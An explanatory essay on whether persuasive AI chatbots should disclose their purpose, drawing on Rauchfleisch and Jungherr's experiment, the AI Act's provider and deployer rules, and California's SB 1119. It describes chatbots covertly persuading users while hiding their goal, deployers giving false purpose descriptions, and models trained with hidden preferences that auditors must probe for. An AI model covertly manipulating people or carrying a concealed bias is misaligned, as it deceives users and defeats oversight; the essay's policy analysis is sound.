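Disclosing an AI's purpose is more likely than labelling it as AI to tell people something they do not already know. Almost everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment recognised the AI without a label, but people who also read its purpose were more aware that it had tried to persuade them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also argue that covert influence is objectionable because its purpose is hidden. If they are right, disclosing the purpose removes the wrong as well as weakening the influence. They suggest adding the purpose to the AI notice and take the regulation on political advertising as a model.

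Such a rule would also burden those with good intentions, including governments that want to use chatbots to explain their policies and build support for them. A city council that openly used a chatbot to argue for a new bus lane might lose less goodwill than the campaign in the experiment did, because the chatbot would not be told to hide its goal, but the experiment cannot show this.

Many chatbots have no single purpose to disclose. The same assistant may suggest a recipe, recommend a saucepan and discuss an election, and a statement that covered all three, such as "This AI is here to help you", would be accurate but uninformative. A more practical rule would apply only when someone has instructed or paid for a chatbot to promote a product, candidate or opinion, and would require the chatbot to name both the sponsor and what it is promoting. California's SB 1119 applies a limited version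 of this rule to children by requiring operators to label any advertising that a companion chatbot shows them.

Lawmakers would also have to decide who makes the disclosure. Article 50(1) applies to providers because they design the system. But when one company builds a chatbot and another uses it for a campaign, the second company, which the AI Act calls the *deployer*, may be the only one that knows the campaign's purpose.

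Deployers could also lie. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed participants the chatbot's actual instructions, but a real campaign would write its own description. It might call its chatbot "an information service about energy", and people who believed this could be less wary than if they had read no description.

Suppose that an honest disclosure reduces a chatbot's influence by 6.8 points, as in the experiment, while a false one increases it by 3 points. If 30 per cent of deployers lie, the average reduction is:

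0.7 × 6.8 − 0.3 × 3 ≈ 3.9 points

The rule still reduces influence on average, but it gives dishonest deployers an advantage of almost 10 points over honest ones. If dishonest deployers also make the most harmful arguments, the rule could leave people worse off.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want purpose disclosures to be binding and open to audit. An auditor could compare the stated purpose with the chatbot's instructions. California's SB 1119 is a precedent for outside checks, as it requires independent auditors to certify their findings on child safety under penalty of perjury. But a company could train a preference into the model, and the written instructions would not reveal it. The auditor would then have to question the chatbot from many points of view and check whether it kept favouring the same side. Audits are also much more likely to restrain a known company than someone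 running anonymous bots on social media, who may ignore both kinds of disclosure.
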